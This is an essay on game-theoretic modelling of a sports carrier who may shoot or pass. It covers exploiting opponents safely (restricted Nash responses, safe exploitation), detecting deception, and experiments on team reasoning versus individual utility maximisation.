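Covering every shot works well against a carrier who is certain to shoot, but most forecasts are less certain. They are based on how the carrier has played against the current defence, and he may play differently once it changes.

The careless carrier from the earlier example (λ = 5, with his own goals worth 1.5 times a teammate's) shoots on 74% of attacks against a defender who covers the pass 5/7 of the time. A defender who treats that rate as fixed will calculate that covering every shot should hold the attack to

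(0.74 × 0.2) + (0.26 × 0.7) ≈ 0.33.

But once the carrier sees that the defender always covers the shot, he shoots only 12% of the time, and the attack scores

(0.12 × 0.2) + (0.88 × 0.7) ≈ 0.64.

The forecast was accurate, and acting on it raised scoring by more than half. The defender gains only about 0.08 goals per attack until the carrier notices, then loses about 0.23 per attack, so one later attack cancels the gain from nearly three earlier ones.

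The table shows how often the attack scores against several fixed defences, assuming this carrier knows how often the defender covers the pass. The last two columns are for carriers who never change what they do.

| Defender covers the pass | Careless carrier shoots | Attack scores | If the carrier always shot | If he always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 0.640 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 1/2 of the time | 53% | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
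| 5/8 of the time | 66% | 0.409 | 0.388 | 0.450 |
| 5/7 of the time | 74% | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Always | 90% | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.300 |

The best fixed defence against the careless carrier covers the pass about 63% of the time and concedes 0.409 goals per attack. That saves one goal in about 180 attacks compared with equilibrium play. Covering the shot a little more often helps at first because he shoots so much, but it also makes him shoot less, and his passes go to a teammate who is more often open. The two effects balance when the defence covers the pass about 63% of the time.

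Even this small gain depends on the carrier having a bonus. If he is just as careless but has no bonus, the same defence concedes 0.424, which is worse than equilibrium play. The defence is worth using only if the odds that the bonus exists are at least about 1.7 to 1.

A carrier who pursues his bonus without error is much easier to exploit. If the defender covers the pass 48% of the time and the carrier knows it, the carrier shoots every time and the attack scores 34%. The bonus helps the defender if he can commit to a mix that the carrier then learns, though it didn't help when both sides knew about the bonus and chose at the same time. The defender has to cover the pass often enough that the carrier still prefers to shoot. If he covers it 47% of the time, the carrier passes every time and the attack scores 51%.

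### Limiting the cost of a wrong forecast

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse than the equilibrium result it does against the most damaging opponent. A strategy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε. A defender who covers the pass half the time concedes 0.35 to a pure shooter, a gain of 0.064 over equilibrium play, but 0.5 to a pure passer, a loss of 0.086, so his strategy is 0.086-safe. In this game, however far he deviates to stop a shooter, each goal he hopes to save puts one and a third goals at risk against a passer.

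Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a way to make this trade in large games. The player imagines an opponent who must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play any strategy. An equilibrium strategy for the player in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is ordinary equilibrium play when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1.

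Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than the restricted response. The free part of the imagined opponent does as much damage as it can, so the player's result in the imagined game is *p* times his result against the model plus (1 − *p*) times his worst-case result. If another strategy did better against the model and had a worst case at least as good, it would also do better in the imagined game, and the restricted response would not be a best response there.

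In the pass-or-shoot game, suppose the defender models the carrier as always shooting. If *p* is below 4/7, the imagined carrier can pass often enough when free to choose to restore the equilibrium mix, so the defender should still cover the pass 5/7 of the time. If *p* is above 4/7, the defender should always cover the shot. Compromises such as covering the pass half the time are restricted responses only when *p* is exactly 4/7. Poker has so many decisions that the response can change much more gradually as *p* rises.

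Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em, with *p* chosen so that exploitability was close to 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table gives average winnings in those units for three strategies, two of which target A60, a very weak program. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the other seven programs | Average against all eight |
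|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The restricted response gives up nearly three-quarters of the winnings against A60 to avoid heavy losses against the other programs. But its high average comes entirely from A60. Against the other seven programs it averages about 7, while equilibrium play averages about 51. It still takes a small loss when the model describes the wrong opponent. The models also typically drew on five million hands, far more evidence than a defender will ever have.

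In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) addressed the shortage of evidence. Their program tracks how often an opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when the confidence interval clearly excludes the equilibrium frequency, and even then it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. Before using a response, it calculates the worst loss any opponent could inflict on it, and rejects the response if that loss exceeds a budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected losses over the budget.

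With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, the program won an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play against 24 flawed opponents. Perfect knowledge of each opponent would have been worth 1.169. A simpler method used the same opponent model but played a full best response half the time and equilibrium the other half. It won 0.227, but one of its strategies could have lost 2.04 per hand.

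Most of the profit the program missed was against opponents whose habits it could not confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs roughly 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. In a version of the test where 12 opponents had small flaws throughout their play, the program exploited one of them after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. A carrier's bonus creates this sort of flaw because it shifts many decisions a little.

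The same trade-off applies to poker programs that learn to exploit opponents. *StratFormer* (2026) reports gains against 8 of 12 opponents, averaging 0.106 big blinds per hand. One variant gained slightly more, 0.111, but was no longer safe against equilibrium play.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A player who uses a restricted response accepts a possible loss from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, looked for a way to exploit an opponent without any expected loss over the whole match. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) summarises their rule, a player keeps track of how much he has gained from the opponent's mistakes and risks at most that amount. He is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least the value of the game, which is what equilibrium play would have given him.

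For example, suppose the carrier sometimes tries a shot from the halfway line that scores 5% of the time whatever the defence does. Equilibrium play concedes 0.414 expected goals per attack, so the defence gains about 0.364 from each of these shots. Without risking more than it has gained from one of them, it can then cover the shot completely on one attack, which risks 0.286, or cover the pass half the time on four attacks, which risks 0.086 each. The gain has to be in expected goals, so the defence can't take more risk just because the carrier happens to miss a good chance.

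In the original pass-or-shoot game, though, the defender can never start exploiting the carrier. Neither a pass nor a shot is a mistake against equilibrium play, so even a carrier who shoots on every attack loses nothing until the defender responds to him. That first response would risk value that the defender has not yet gained from the carrier's mistakes. This stronger guarantee therefore prevents the defender from exploiting some predictable opponents.

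The method also requires a known equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that the method has worked in small two-player games, but that the methods for computing the equilibrium do not scale to games such as no-limit Texas Hold'em. Strong programs for such games have to rely on simplified versions of them.

### Responding to an estimate of rationality

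These guarantees protect a player against any opponent, however skilful. A player who can tell that his opponent is careless may be able to do better. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) introduces Albatross, a program that estimates every other player's rationality parameter during a single game and adapts to it.

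Albatross trains two neural networks. The first learns how players behave when they all have the same level of rationality and know it, for every level from random to nearly perfect. The second learns the best way to play with or against those players, given each one's level. During a game, Albatross estimates another player's level, λ, by finding the value that makes their moves so far most probable, and gives it to the second network. The estimate usually settles within 20 to 30 moves.

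This approach assumes that the other players do not yet know how Albatross plays. A *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium* assumes instead that a weak player knows the strong player's strategy and responds to it with errors. The assumption matters in the pass-or-shoot game. When both players have λ = 5 and nobody has a bonus, the carrier passes 58% of the time. A defender who exploits this by always covering the pass concedes about 0.385 when they first meet. Once the carrier learns what the defender is doing, this rises to 0.446.

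Mahlau and colleagues tested Albatross in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. When its partner was a program trained to imitate people, Albatross earned 37.6% more reward on average than the best earlier method, and it outperformed every other method in four of five kitchens. It leaves a reliable partner to deliver a finished soup and starts the next one, but delivers the soup itself if the partner seems careless. Small errors in estimating the partner's rationality did little harm, but a large overestimate greatly reduced the reward.

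In Battlesnake, where snakes compete to survive on a grid, Albatross did better against weak opponents than AlphaZero, a program that assumes everyone plays well. The advantage disappeared against strong opponents, which had few weaknesses to exploit.

Albatross also did well when paired with cooks who had fixed habits, such as putting dishes everywhere. It had the highest average reward in five of six such tests, though two of its leads were very small. In the sixth, a rival method had the highest average reward. That method had trained with partners pursuing hidden rewards of their own, a setup closer to the problem of a carrier with a private incentive.

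A single number for rationality cannot represent such an incentive. Suppose an observer watches the careless carrier and assumes that he wants only team goals. If the defender always covers the pass, the carrier shoots 90% of the time, and the observer estimates that λ is about 11. If the defender always covers the shot, the observer estimates 4. The true value is 5 in both cases. The first estimate is too high because shooting is also right for the team in that case, so the observer mistakes the carrier's greed for skill.

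### A faked selfish streak

A carrier who knows that the defence is studying him may shoot more often than he wants to, wait for the defender to start covering the shot, and then pass. The deception doesn't reduce his team's chance of scoring while the defender keeps to equilibrium play. Once the defender switches to covering every shot, a pass scores 70% of the time.

Li and Huang tested their program against an opponent of this kind, which showed a strong bad habit and then played a best response once the program tried to exploit it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with its budget and 1.25 without it. The budget limited the opponent's gains without detecting the deception.

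Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, tried to detect deception. The victim in their model reasons one level less deeply than the deceiver, so none of the victim's hypotheses describes the deceiver. In their main example, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money in each of 12 rounds, and neither player gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver believes the sender either makes random offers or bargains in one of two simple ways.

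The deceiver opens with a generous offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and that refusing them is pointless, since a random sender will not respond to a refusal. The deceiver then makes low offers. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so a receiver using Bayes' rule never treats the low ones as evidence that the sender is not random.

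Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two further tests for each type of sender on his list:

- whether the offers look typical of that type. One version of this test compresses the list of offers with the file-compression program gzip and compares the result with simulated lists. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random;
- whether the receiver's total reward is within the range he should expect from that type.

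The receiver rules out any type that fails either test for the rest of the game. If every type fails, he concludes that he cannot model his opponent and stops trying to predict him. In a zero-sum game, he then plays to make his worst result as good as possible. In the bargaining game, he refuses every later offer. Refusing hurts him too, but a deceiver who can foresee the refusals has a reason to be less greedy. In one setting, the tests reduced the ratio of the deceiver's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%.

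A defender could use a similar test. If he expects a carrier to shoot 74% of the time, three passes in a row should happen less than 2% of the time. But by the third pass, a carrier who waited until the defender always covered the shot has already gained about 0.86 expected goals over equilibrium play. The defender can easily return to covering the pass 5/7 of the time.

But the alarm would not prove that the carrier was faking. The careless carrier with a real bonus passes 88% of the time against this defence, so he would trigger it on his first three attacks about two-thirds of the time. A carrier who knows the rule could also avoid the alarm by shooting on every third attack, and his team would still score 53% of the time.

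Alon and colleagues found the same weaknesses in their simulations. The deceiver knew the tests and varied his offers to stay within them for as long as this benefited him. With strict settings, the receiver rejected senders who really were random and lost most of his reward. Some settings also more than halved the receiver's reward against one of the deceivers. No setting was best against every sender. The tests also cannot be used to identify what a deceiver wants, so they would not help a defender decide whether a carrier has a bonus.

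### When the defender has teammates

None of these experiments sets one team against another, and a team can deceive in ways that an individual cannot. A coach could call for more shots in the first half, so that the carrier starts to look selfish to the defence while obeying every call, and then call for passes in the second half.

The guarantees still hold if the carrier's motives change, because they limit the goals conceded whether he passes from loyalty, carelessness or cunning. But they assume the game has a known value, and Schulman and Vazirani showed that a match with several players on each side may not have one. A defence would then have to measure its risk against something else, such as the best result it can guarantee by itself.

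A defender who acts on his forecast may also depart from his own team's plan. If he moves to cover the shot while his teammates still expect him to cover the pass, two defenders may cover the shot and nobody the pass. The risk is then greater than in the pass-or-shoot table, unless he can tell his teammates his forecast before he acts.

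## Whether utilities alone can describe a team player

Every model of the carrier so far has given him a utility function and let him choose by it, with or without mistakes. Radke and Orchard suspected that utilities may not be enough. Their remark could mean any of three things:

- the player values more than goals, points or money;
- no single utility function, fixed in advance, fits all his choices;
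- he does not choose by asking what is best for him, given what the others will do.

Players value more than points and money, which is no objection to utility because a utility function can also include a wish for a century or affection for a teammate. Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning*, notes that game theorists usually take utilities to cover everything that motivates a player.

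The other two claims would make it harder to predict a player from his utilities. If no fixed utility function fits him, an analyst who works out his utilities from one match can't rely on them in the next. If he doesn't look for his own best response, an opponent could know his utilities exactly and still predict him wrongly. This last claim doesn't cover a player who makes mistakes, because he is still looking for his best response.

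### The Hi-Lo game

The best-known argument against individual best response uses a game in which the players have no conflict at all. Each picks Hi or Lo without talking to the other, and they get these payoffs:

| | Partner picks Hi | Partner picks Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Player picks Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player picks Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a code word, the carrier and his teammate play a game like this. Suppose the defender covers the pass half the time and an attack always fails when the two attackers do different things. The attack then scores 50% of the time if both go for the pass and 35% if both go for the shot. It seems obvious that both should go for the pass, but it is hard to explain why.

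The argument has five premises:

1. Hi–Hi and Lo–Lo are both Nash equilibria.
2. A player who wants his own best response has a reason to pick Hi only if he thinks his partner is likely enough to pick it.
3. His partner is in the same position, so neither can find a reason to expect Hi.
4. Caring more about each other does not help them.
5. Nearly everyone picks Hi anyway.

The first two are arithmetic. If the partner picks Hi with probability *h*, Hi is worth 2*h* and Lo is worth 1 − *h*, so Hi is better when *h* is above 1/3. The third is that the players can't establish that *h* is above 1/3 by reasoning from the rules and from each other's rationality. Each should pick Hi if the other will, and the other will pick Hi if he expects the first to, and so on without end.

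The fourth premise rules out the reward weights that describe a generous or loyal player. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, give the example of a player who puts a weight of 0.6 on his own payoff and 0.4 on his partner's. Hi–Hi is then worth (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 2) = 2 to him, as before. Any weights that add up to one leave the value of every outcome unchanged, because the two players' payoffs are always equal. A player who adds the payoffs together gets 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, which doubles the payoffs but leaves the game otherwise the same. A liking for equality makes no difference either, since the players are equal at every outcome.

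*Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) cites an experiment in which more than 96% of players picked Hi.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden concluded that people reason as a team. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Bacharach's definition, in which someone who team reasons works out the best combination of actions for the whole team and then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is Hi–Hi, so each player picks Hi and avoids the endless regress.

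On this conclusion, a team reasoner still needs utilities to work out which combination is best, but he uses them to answer a different question.

### Other ways to reach Hi

The third premise is the weakest when the argument is about real people. Two perfectly rational strangers might have no reason to expect Hi from each other, but a real player has experience of how other people behave. If he has learned from it that more than a third of them pick Hi, Hi is his best response, and he does not need to reason as a member of a team to choose it.

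John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with the problem in 1988 by adding the principle of *payoff dominance*: if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, rational players will choose it. This rule predicts the right outcome without changing individual utilities, but it does not explain how the players arrive at that equilibrium. According to Colman and colleagues, Harsanyi and Selten acknowledged that it was only a temporary measure.

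Level-k reasoning does offer an explanation for why players choose Hi. Against a partner who picks at random, Hi is worth 1 on average and Lo 0.5, so a level-1 player picks Hi. A level-2 player expects this and also picks Hi, as do players at every higher level. Colman and colleagues object that each player thinks he reasons more deeply than his partner, which can't be true of both. They also point out that a perfectly rational player could not believe his partner was choosing at random, because he would know that the partner had followed the same reasoning to Hi. This second objection is weak, because level-k is a theory about people who are not perfectly rational.

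Two more theories keep individual utility. In *social projection*, which the psychologist Joachim Krueger and others have defended, people expect members of their own group to act as they do. If a player starts with no idea what his partner will do and treats his own choice as a single piece of evidence, he should put the chance of a match at 2/3. Hi is then worth 4/3 and Lo 2/3. Colman and colleagues answer that the expectation comes from the choice, so the expectation can't also be the reason for the choice. They prefer *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, in which a player acts as though his partner will foresee his choice and respond as well as possible. Picking Hi would then earn him 2 and Lo 1.

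So the Hi-Lo game shows that utilities alone don't determine a forecast, because the forecaster also needs to know what the players expect of each other. It does not show where those expectations come from, or that players choose without relying on them. To find out, researchers need games in which the theories make different predictions.

In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both chase hares. If only one goes after the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. Against a partner who chooses at random, the stag is worth 4.5 on average and the hare 7.5, so level-k players chase hares at every level above zero, while team reasoners hunt the stag. In a 1998 experiment that Colman and colleagues cite, 79% of players chose the stag. At that rate, a player would have earned more on average from the hare (7.79) than from the stag (7.11). Those who chose the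 stag either overestimated how likely their partners were to choose it or were not trying to maximise their own earnings.

But they may simply have been generous. A player who counts his partner's payoff as much as his own should choose the stag whenever he thinks his partner has more than a 3/8 chance of choosing it. The same difficulty arises throughout the literature. Generosity may look like team reasoning when the two players' payoffs can differ. In games like Hi-Lo, where the payoffs are always the same, generosity makes no difference, but level-k reasoning usually leads to the same choice as team reasoning.

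### The 2008 experiments

Colman and colleagues ran two experiments in 2008 on the same 81 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester. Each person played with an anonymous partner in the room. After each experiment, the researchers drew one game at random and paid the players what they had earned in it, between £4 and £13 in the first experiment and between £5 and £9 in the second.

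In the first experiment, players read four short stories and chose one of five ways to assign money to themselves and their partner. Each player then received what he had assigned himself plus what his partner had assigned him. The table shows the option with the highest total and the one that paid the chooser most. Few people chose the other three options, which were altruistic, equal or competitive.

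| Story | Highest total (self / partner) | Most for self (self / partner) | Chose highest total | Chose most for self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money for charity | £5 / £6 | £6 / £4 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaign against genetically modified crops | £4 / £6 | £6 / £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £5 / £6 | £6 / £2 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £4 / £5 | £5 / £2 | 22% | 59% |

Colman and colleagues had written the charity and campaign stories to encourage people to think as a group, and the other two to encourage them to think of themselves. In *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* (2008), Sugden replied that this experiment can't distinguish team reasoning from ordinary concern for the other person. The amount a player gives his partner here doesn't depend on what the partner does, so someone who cares about both payoffs can choose the highest total without thinking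 about a joint plan.

Sugden's criticism is right, but the differences between the stories are also a problem for explanations based on utility. Giving up £1 gained a player's partner £2 in the charity story and £4 in the prize draw. Anyone who put enough weight on his partner's money to make the sacrifice for £2 should have been even more willing to make it for £4. Yet 59% made the sacrifice in the charity story and only 23% in the prize draw, although the same people took part in both and real money went to the players each time.

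No fixed weight on the partner's money can explain that drop. A utility function that also depends on the story could explain it, if people like to behave well when charity is involved. Different expectations could also explain it, if people are generous only to partners they think will be generous back. Of those who chose the highest total in the charity story, 77% expected their partner to do the same.

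The second experiment used five games with three options each and no stories. In all of them, both players did better if both chose C than if both chose E, but only E–E was a Nash equilibrium. For example, in the first game C–C paid each player £8 and E–E paid each £6. The last two columns show which option would earn a player the most against a partner who chooses C and against one who chooses at random.

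| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Best against C | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | D | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | E | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E | E |

Most players chose C in every game, so the Nash equilibrium predicted their choices poorly. Sugden thought the most credible explanation was that some people were team reasoners and others reasoned as cognitive hierarchy theory describes, which is closely related to level-k.

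Game 4 supports this. In the other four games, the most popular alternative to C was the best choice both against a random partner and against a partner who chooses C, so the people who chose it might have been either level-1 players or exploiters who expected their partners to cooperate. In game 4, exploiters would choose E and level-1 players would choose C. Only 7% chose E, and the share choosing C rose to 86%.

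Between 76% and 88% of the people who chose C, depending on the game, expected their partner to choose C as well. Each could have made £1 more by switching, and Colman and colleagues take this as evidence that they were maximising the pair's payoff. But switching would also have cost the partner £3, or £2 in game 3. Someone who cared half as much about their partner's money as their own would have had no reason to switch in any of the five games. Choosing C is therefore good evidence that players value more than their own money, but it doesn't show that they had stopped looking for their own best response.

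### Games that separate the explanations

*Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) avoids both difficulties with a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount. If not, both lose the larger of the two numbers. Their payoffs are always identical, so generosity makes no difference, but the theories predict different choices. A team reasoner chooses 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, the best choices are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average, while 10 loses 8.

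When 44 people in Amsterdam played with a human partner, 64% chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer picked the partner's number at random, only 14% of the same people chose 10, so they were evidently not just drawn to the biggest number. But they responded poorly to the random partner, and their most popular choice was 1, which is never the best. Even if every choice of 1, 2 or 3 with a human partner was a poor attempt at level-1 reasoning, that would account for only 16% of people.

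In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule made the best number harder to find. In one version, players had to work out 8!/7!. Between 46% and 50% still made the team's best choice. Some people seem to have doubted their partners. Of the 35 who chose different numbers with a human partner and with a computer certain to choose the best number, 26 went lower with the human.

This is strong evidence against level-k reasoning from a random starting point, but it doesn't show that 10 was a bad choice for an individual. Since 64% of people chose 10, it won about 2.7 on average, and every other number lost money. Anyone who correctly guessed what others would do, for whatever reason, would also have chosen 10.

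Team reasoning does much worse in some other games. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) had 126 students in Trento play 18 games. In each, two players each picked one of three circles and earned money only if they picked the same one. Two of the circles were mirror images. In one game, two circles paid €10 to each player and the third paid €9 to each. Two players who both go for €10 can't tell which of those circles the other will pick, so they match only half the time and earn €5 each on average. The team's best choice is therefore the €9 circle, but a level-1 player goes for €10.

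The share of people who made the team's best choice ranged from 1.6% to 96.8% across the games, and was lowest when the mirror-image circles paid €10 and €9 and the third paid €8 and €7. People were more likely to choose as team reasoners when the team's best option paid both players equally, and less likely when each of the other circles would have paid both players more. Faillo and colleagues found little sign of fixed types, since most people behaved like team reasoners in some games and like level-k players in others.

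Two other studies also found a mixture of team reasoning and level-k reasoning. In the 2014 experiment by Colman and colleagues, 68 people played 12 more complicated games. Level-1 reasoning accounted for 37% of choices in the games with three options and 46% in those with four, while team reasoning accounted for 20% and 27%. In all, 79% of players reported using more than one reason in the same game. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) had players explain their choices. Team reasoning was important when both players would earn the same, but when their payoffs differed, players often used level-k reasoning and failed to coordinate. A private bonus creates this kind of asymmetry between a carrier and his teammate.

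If team reasoning depends on belonging to a group, people should do more of it with those they feel close to. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2023), in *Testing team reasoning*, tried to create that feeling among 632 people online by having them read a passage full of "we" and "our" and enter a lottery they would win or lose together, but it didn't work. People who felt closer to their partner made somewhat more choices that fitted team reasoning, but the correlation was only 0.18. In a second experiment, in the laboratory, 46.4% of people paired with strangers played a team-reasoning strategy, compared with 20.6% of people paired with friends. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to predict each other instead. Professional teammates, who have watched each other for years, may do the same.

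*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) removes the role of expectations altogether. In its 24 games, 100 people claimed discs scattered on a grid. Each disc paid the player who claimed it, but paid nothing if both players did. Claiming every disc could therefore never reduce a player's own earnings, whatever the partner did. Even so, more than half of players claimed them all in only four games, and the share ranged from 35% to 63% across the games. Most of the others claimed a fair share.

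These players were clearly not maximising their own money. But claiming a disc that your partner also claims takes its value away from him, so someone who cares equally about both payoffs should not claim a disc that he thinks his partner will probably claim. Generosity is a possible explanation here, as it was for the stag hunters.

### Can a utility function fit anything?

A defender of utility can answer all these experiments in the same way. Whatever people do, he can say, some utility function will describe it, so long as their choices are consistent. The answer rests on *representation theorems*, which state the conditions under which a person's choices can be summed up in numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous one in the 1940s. It concerns choices between gambles with known probabilities and requires four things:

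- *completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles;
- *transitivity*: if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C;
- *continuity*: if he prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to him as B;
- *independence*: if he prefers A to B, he also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in its place.

If his preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles as he does. Only its zero point and its unit are arbitrary. For example, suppose a carrier is indifferent between a guaranteed goal by his teammate and a 2/3 chance of scoring himself. If we assign a utility of 0 to not scoring and 1 to a teammate's goal, his own goal must have a utility of 1.5, since 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

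The theorem is about the pattern of a person's choices, not how he arrives at them, so a team reasoner whose choices are consistent has a utility function like anyone else. But we can't infer from that function that he looks for his own best response, or what he would do in a game he has not yet played.

Real people also break the conditions. Suppose a captain considers two penalty takers equally good choices but would rather toss a coin between them than name one. Independence implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as naming either player, so the captain's preference violates it. The usual fix is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "taking the penalty after a fair toss" and "taking the penalty because the captain said so" are different outcomes. The captain's preference is then consistent with independence.

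That repair is sensible because people do care about fairness, but nothing limits how far an analyst can take it. If an outcome can include every detail of the situation, the analyst can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the player did and 0 to everything else. This fits any behaviour, and it is one of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be as simple as any other.

The same trick works on Hi-Lo. If both players get 1 for Hi–Hi and 0 for everything else, Hi can never do worse than Lo, so individual players have a reason to pick it. But with these utilities, matching on Lo is worthless. A player who learned that his partner had already picked Lo would have no reason to prefer either option, whereas a real player would pick Lo to get the original game's payoff of 1 for Lo–Lo. The analyst could keep adding exceptions to fix such problems. Duijf proposes a less arbitrary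 version, in which people value the group actions they take part in. It would rival team reasoning if an analyst could measure that motive in one game and use it to predict choices in another.

Each exception reduces what the analyst can predict. Suppose the carrier's bonus depends on five ranges of the score, four periods of the match and whether he has broken his record. The analyst then has 40 bonuses to estimate, and learning about one doesn't help him estimate the others. The defence in the earlier example typically needed about 70 attacks to be confident that a single bonus existed, so it would need about 2,800 for all 40.

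Details like these also make it harder to separate what a player wants from what he believes. Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1954 to cases where nobody states the probabilities, so that a person's choices reveal his beliefs as well as his utilities. To do so, Savage had to assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on the circumstances where it occurs. Without that assumption, a carrier who shoots more when his team is ahead could again be either selfish or overconfident.

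### A player who changes with the score

Suppose the carrier follows the plan when his team is behind and plays for himself when it is ahead. Describing him takes two utility functions if the only outcomes are "I score", "my teammate scores" and "nobody scores", but one may be enough if the outcomes also include the result of the match.

Suppose a win is worth 10 to a player and each goal he scores is worth another 1, whether his team is ahead or behind. When his team is one goal behind, a goal by him or a teammate raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, so a teammate's goal is worth 3 to him and his own is worth 4. When his team is three ahead, a goal adds only 2 percentage points, so a teammate's goal is worth 0.2 and his own is worth 1.2.

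The defender covers the pass 5/7 of the time, as before, and the carrier hears the call to pass. A pass scores 41.4% of the time. The carrier's teammate has already run into space, so we assume a shot scores only 20% of the time.

| | Value of passing | Value of shooting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behind | 0.414 × 3 = 1.24 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 | Pass |
| Three ahead | 0.414 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 | Shoot |

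His wishes have not changed between the two rows, only how much a goal matters to the result. On this account, being ahead or behind is not what counts, and that separates it from the idea that he becomes more loyal when his team is in trouble:

| Situation | Fixed utility | More loyal when behind |
|---|---|---|
| One behind, with time left | Follows the plan | Follows the plan |
| Three ahead | Plays for himself | Plays for himself |
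| Four behind, two minutes left | Plays for himself | Follows the plan |
| One ahead, under pressure | Follows the plan | Plays for himself |

A utility function with a separate bonus for every score would fit either pattern after the match, but it could not predict the last two rows in advance. So an opponent who has watched the carrier only in the first two situations should look for film of the others.

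An observer could show that no fixed utility fits the player only by finding that he chooses differently when the possible results, their chances and his beliefs are all the same. For example, a coach might tell him before one match that "we" need a goal and before another that "you" need a goal. If that alone changed whether he passed, the charity and prize-draw stories would describe him better than the calculation above.

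An observer could test whether the carrier looks for his own best response by changing how likely he thinks his teammate is to go for the pass. In the attack with no code word, a carrier who wants only a team goal should go for the pass if he thinks there is at least a 41% chance that his teammate will too. Suppose a new teammate does so only 30% of the time. Passing then scores 0.3 × 50% = 15% of the time and shooting 0.7 × 35% = 24.5%, so a carrier looking for his best response shoots. One who does his part in the team's best combination still passes.

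Even this test depends on which version of team reasoning is right. According to *Choosing to Cooperate* (2020), Bacharach's players may do their part and find that the others have not done theirs, while Sugden's do their part only if they are assured that the others will too. If Sugden is right, the carrier would not trust the new teammate enough to reason as a team, and a defender who saw him shoot could not tell him from a player who had never reasoned as a team.

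## Models that use identity, beliefs and context

*Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics* cites a sociological theory of identity for group alignment, rather than a set of reward weights like a credo. In this sense, a player is aligned with his team if he sees himself as a member and acts like one. He may pass because that is what a good teammate does, even when his rewards favour a shot.

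Other models make a player's utility depend on what he thinks others expect of him, what he thinks they want, or how hard his decision is.

### Acting in character

The sociologist David Heise developed *affect control theory* in the 1970s. As Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup explain in *Affect Control Theory*, it assumes that people in the same culture have similar feelings about identities and actions, and that they try to keep events consistent with those feelings. Researchers measure the feelings by asking people to rate words on three scales, which conventionally run from −4.3 to 4.3:

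- *evaluation*, from bad to good;
- *potency*, from weak to powerful;
- *activity*, from quiet to lively.

An event changes these impressions for a while. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice than professors in general. The theory's *deflection* is the total of the squared gaps between the usual feelings *f* and the impressions *τ* that the event creates:

*D* = Σ (*f* − *τ*)².

The actor, the action and the recipient each have three ratings, which makes nine gaps. The theory predicts that people choose actions with low deflection.

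*Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017) gives ratings that can be applied to the carrier. On evaluation, "friend" scores 2.8, "scrooge" −2.2, "collaborate with" 1.44 and "abandon" −2.3. When the call is to pass, passing could count as collaborating with the teammate and shooting as abandoning him.

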